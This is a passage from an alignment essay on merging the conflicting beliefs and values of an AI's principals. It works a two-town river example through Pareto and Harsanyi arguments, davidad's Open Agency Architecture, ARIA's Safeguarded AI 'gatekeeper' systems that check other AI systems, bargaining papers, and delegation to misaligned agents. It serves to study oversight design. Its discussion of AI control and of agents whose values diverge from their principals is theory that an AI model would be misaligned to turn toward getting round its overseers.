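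The case against X is stronger when the alternative is Y than when it is Z. X gives the towns a total of 10 whether the river is high or low, and Y gives them 12, so an AI that weights the towns equally can prefer Y without estimating the chance of a high river. Z gives them 18 if the river is high but only 7 if it is low. The AI should prefer Z to X only if it puts the chance of a high river above 27%, and B puts it lower than that.

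With equal weights on tastes, the AI never chooses X, so its beliefs matter only for the choice between Y and Z. If the probability of a high river is $p$, Z is worth $3.5 + 5.5p$ to each town, which is more than Y's 6 when $p$ is above about 0.455. If A's belief has weight $w$, averaging the two beliefs gives $p = 0.2 + 0.6w$, so the AI switches from Z to Y when $w$ falls below about 0.42. With geometric pooling, it switches at about 0.43. The choice between Y and Z therefore depends much more on whom the AI trusts than on how it pools their beliefs.

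The weights on tastes matter less here. If the AI puts the probability at 0.5, X is worth 5 however it weights the towns' tastes, because each town has an even chance of getting 10. If B has 80% of the weight on both beliefs and tastes, X scores 6.08, just above Y, so the AI respects the towns' shared preference. With the same weights, it would still overrule a shared preference in some other choice.

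The AI might also find a better option, such as waiting until the river level is known, then building the canal if the river is high and using the reservoir if it is low. A would expect 8.4 from waiting and B would expect 6.6. A would now prefer waiting to X, so the towns would no longer agree on X. Waiting scores 7.5 under the averaging rule and 6.6 under the worst-case rule, so an AI using either rule would wait if the delay caused no loss. The averaging AI would accept a loss of up to 1.25 per town, and the worst-case AI up to 0.6.

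### Checks for a merged system

Anyone judging such a system can start by asking the principals how they rank the options, then list the cases where the system disagrees with all of them and apply the no-betting Pareto test, which X failed, to each one. If the AI instead chose a policy that gave each town a certain 5 when the reservoir would give each a certain 6, the towns' disagreement about the river could not explain the choice. The developers would need another reason for it, and the most likely explanation would be a mistake.

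They should also find out where the system's probabilities come from. "A 50% chance of a high river" could be a forecast from rainfall data or just the midpoint between 0.8 and 0.2. B might reasonably change its mind on hearing the forecast, but it would learn nothing from the midpoint if it already knew A's estimate. If the AI presents a compromise as a forecast, B may accept the canal because B thinks there is new evidence.

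An evaluator should test the weights separately by varying them, noting where the choice changes, and asking whether anyone could justify the chosen weights that precisely. If A's weight is 0.5 and the choice changes at 0.42, a modest reason to trust B's forecasters more would be enough to change the policy. B could also change the policy by lying. If B reports a probability below about 0.11 instead of 0.2, the equal-weight average falls below 0.455 and B gets the reservoir, which it prefers to the canal.

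Finally, the evaluator can write down before the season what each town would say afterwards. If the AI builds the canal and the river is low, both towns get 3.5. B can say that it expected this, ranked the canal last, and would have received 10 under the contract both towns wanted. If the AI uses the reservoir and the river is high, A can point out that the canal would have given each town 9. If the AI chooses X, the town that loses gets nothing, although it had agreed to the terms.

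A complaint does not prove the choice was bad, since good decisions can turn out badly. But the AI, or whoever is responsible for it, should be able to give the same defence after the outcome as before it. In the canal case, the defence is that the AI gave both forecasts equal weight. B may reject this defence, but should have had the chance to do so before the AI started building.

### Extrapolated volition and Harsanyi's theorem

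*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* bases its case for a weighted sum of utilities on the Pareto principle and on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which take the probabilities as given. When the towns disagree about the river, an AI that builds the canal maximises a weighted sum of utilities but makes a choice that both towns oppose.

One commenter raised this problem, citing research on the conflict between Savage's axioms and the Pareto principle. Another replied that it hardly matters for a very capable AI, which could estimate probabilities more accurately than anyone else. The Pareto condition could then apply to what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI did.

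This would work in the river case if the AI had better evidence. If its forecast were 0.5 and both towns accepted it, both would rank Z first and X last. If the forecast were 0.8, A would slightly prefer X and B would prefer Z. But this would be an ordinary conflict of interests, which a weighted sum can settle.

The reply fits extrapolated volition better than it fits an AI that needs its principals' consent, because extrapolated volition already replaces people's actual wishes with what they would want if they knew more. The reply also assumes that there is a correct probability for the AI to find. The first commenter thought that whether one exists depends on what prior probabilities are and whether people share them.

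The discussion also considers adding an exception to an AI that breaks the Pareto condition: if one option is best for everyone in expectation, the AI must choose it. The resulting AI would no longer satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as the river case shows. Suppose the averaging AI has this exception, and a fourth policy, V, gives A 8.5 and B 2.5 for certain. The AI chooses Y over V, by an average of 6 to 5.5, and V over X, by 5.5 to 5. The towns disagree about both choices, so the exception does not apply. But both towns prefer X to Y, so the AI must choose X over Y, which makes its choices cyclic.

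Another example in the comments shows that a weighted sum can fail to secure consent even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. One agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants 90% turned into staples. Without an AI they will fight, and each has a 30% chance of winning. Either agent would rather fight than let the other have everything, but both would accept a coin toss, which gives each a 50% chance. As in Diamond's single-prize example, a weighted sum never ranks the coin toss above both certain outcomes.

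The agents could toss the coin first and then build an AI that serves the winner, but the loser would then have a strong reason to stop the project. One commenter observed that people who can study an AI's design in advance may try to shut it down if they learn they will do badly under it.

### An architecture that records disagreement

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), the software engineer David Dalrymple, known as davidad, proposed a system that keeps facts and values apart. Some AI services would help people build a formal model of the world, and others would help them express what they want in the model's terms. A version-control system, like those programmers use to track code changes, would record who had reviewed each part of the model, where people deferred to one another and where they agreed to disagree.

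A "bargaining solver" would then calculate how much utility each stakeholder would get from each policy and select a Pareto-optimal bargain, using a random draw if necessary. Stakeholders would receive reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it, then decide whether to deploy the policy through a collective procedure such as a weighted majority vote.

The draft does not specify whose probabilities the solver should use when people have agreed to disagree. If it uses each town's own probability for the river, it selects X, which each town expects to be worth 8. If it uses the midpoint of the two probabilities, it selects Z. The draft's world model can also contain a set of probability distributions, and the system would test policies against pessimistic simulations. If the solver scores each policy by each town's lowest expected value over probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8,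 X scores 2 for each town, Z scores 4.6 and Y scores 6, so it selects Y. Both towns would vote for X, so the final vote would not reveal that its appeal depends on their conflicting beliefs.

Another part of the proposal avoids some of this difficulty. Instead of aiming at extrapolated volition, davidad wanted formal requirements that would limit the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. A requirement that neither town ever get less than 3 would rule out X, whatever anyone believed about the river. A minimum of 5 would also rule out Z. The towns would have to agree on the minimum, which river levels were possible and what each policy would deliver, but not on how likely each level was. If the requirement allowed a small chance of failure, they would have to agree on those probabilities too.

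In March 2024, davidad added a note to the draft saying it had been largely superseded by his programme thesis for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The original plan for that £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, was to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that would check other AI systems against a formal world model and safety requirements. A funding call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million for social and institutional research. Its open problems included finding bargaining methods for irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' "goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". That list omitted differences in belief, which can produce the same conflicts.

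The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that frontier AI had improved faster than he expected, so he no longer saw much value in paying a dedicated team to develop the AI capabilities the programme needed. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reports that he then handed the programme over to Nora Ammann and became its technical adviser. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) set out a new plan to build open-source tools with which AI agents can produce formally verified software and models, starting with cybersecurity. She also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

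Merging preferences remains on its list of unsolved problems. Ammann wants processes in which people deliberate about acceptable risks, and bargaining methods that work with incomplete information about their preferences and attitudes to risk. Both could help the towns, but a bargaining method that takes only their preferences as input cannot identify X as a bet.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team the programme funds, shows how this can happen. It studies which options a society should consent to, given each voter's utility for every option and the lowest utility that voter finds acceptable. An option can fail because too few people accept it, because a minority strongly objects, or because a clearly better option exists. Under the paper's basic rule for protecting minorities, a group can block an option if all its members find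 it unacceptable and all rank a large enough share of the other options above it. The smaller the group, the larger this share must be.

Suppose each town reports the utilities it expects and accepts any policy worth at least 5. B finds Z, the canal, unacceptable. To block an option, a group containing half the voters needs to rank more than half the options above it. B is one of two voters and ranks both other policies above Z, so it can block Z. Both towns accept X, and neither can block it. Dong and colleagues' model does not represent beliefs separately, so it treats X like any other policy that the towns expect to be worth 8.

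*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) uses even less information. Stakeholders answer only "accept" or "reject", and the aim is to find an AI deployment that all of them will approve, or prove that none exists. The deployment can be a mixture, such as sending 90% of traffic to a powerful but risky model and 10% to a safer one. If both towns accepted only policies they expected to be worth at least 7, X would be the only one of the three that both accepted. Their answers would not show that A was counting on a high river and B on a low one.

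### When to accept an agent that disagrees

A town can rely on an AI that doesn't share all its beliefs and values, just as a patient can rely on a doctor who doesn't. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out when a principal should hand decisions to such an agent, based on the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach, meaning the options and situations available to it.

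Handing over every possible decision is hard to justify. If the principal and the agent have the same values, it is justified only if the principal trusts the agent's estimates completely. Whenever she learns that the agent expects an option to be worth at least some amount, she must come to expect at least that much too. For cases where their values may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some further assumptions, that it is justified only if, once she has learned the agent's beliefs and values, she would prefer one act to another only when the agent does too.

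No AI can meet this condition for both towns if they would still disagree after learning how it works. A prefers Z to Y and B prefers Y to Z, so whatever the AI prefers, at least one town has a reason not to trust it with every decision.

Delegating a limited class of decisions requires much less. Suppose a principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. Her agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. She thinks the agent is underconfident, and is sure it will rain if the agent says 60% and stay dry if the agent says 40%. She should let the agent decide, because it will do better than she would if the price is between 40 and 60 cents and make the same choice otherwise. Yet if the price were 90 cents and she learned that the agent had said 60%, she would want to accept the bet and the agent would refuse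 it.

Better information does not always make up for different values. In another example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, each with equal probability. Alice can open it and take whatever is inside, or leave it and get nothing. She expects 2 from opening it. Bob can first look in another box and learn one of the amounts that hers does not contain. If he shared her values, she could expect about 2.33 by leaving the choice to him. But half the time Bob values opening the box at 4 more than she does, and the other half at 3 less. This lowers her expected payoff from leaving the choice to him to about 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

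Delegating to an agent with greater reach can be worthwhile even if the agent has no better information. Herrmann and colleagues describe an agent who has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can choose from the opportunities in five boxes, while she can choose from those in only three. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice can expect about 0.67 on her own and 1.9 through the agent, so she would gain from delegating even if the agent charged a fee of 1. Greater reach can also do harm if the agent encounters worse options than Alice would have faced herself.

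The shared AI may likewise be able to arrange policies that neither town could manage alone. Suppose each town could get 5 by itself. Both should then accept an AI that will choose the reservoir, which is worth 6 to each. If the AI will choose the canal, A should accept because it expects 7.9, but B should refuse because it expects only 4.6.

The canal is worth more than 5 to B if B thinks the chance of a high river is above about 27%, so B could change its mind without adopting the AI's probability of 50%. Modest new evidence could raise B's estimate from 20% to above that 27% threshold. Learning that the AI had averaged the two towns' forecasts would not change B's estimate, because B has already considered A's forecast and kept its own.
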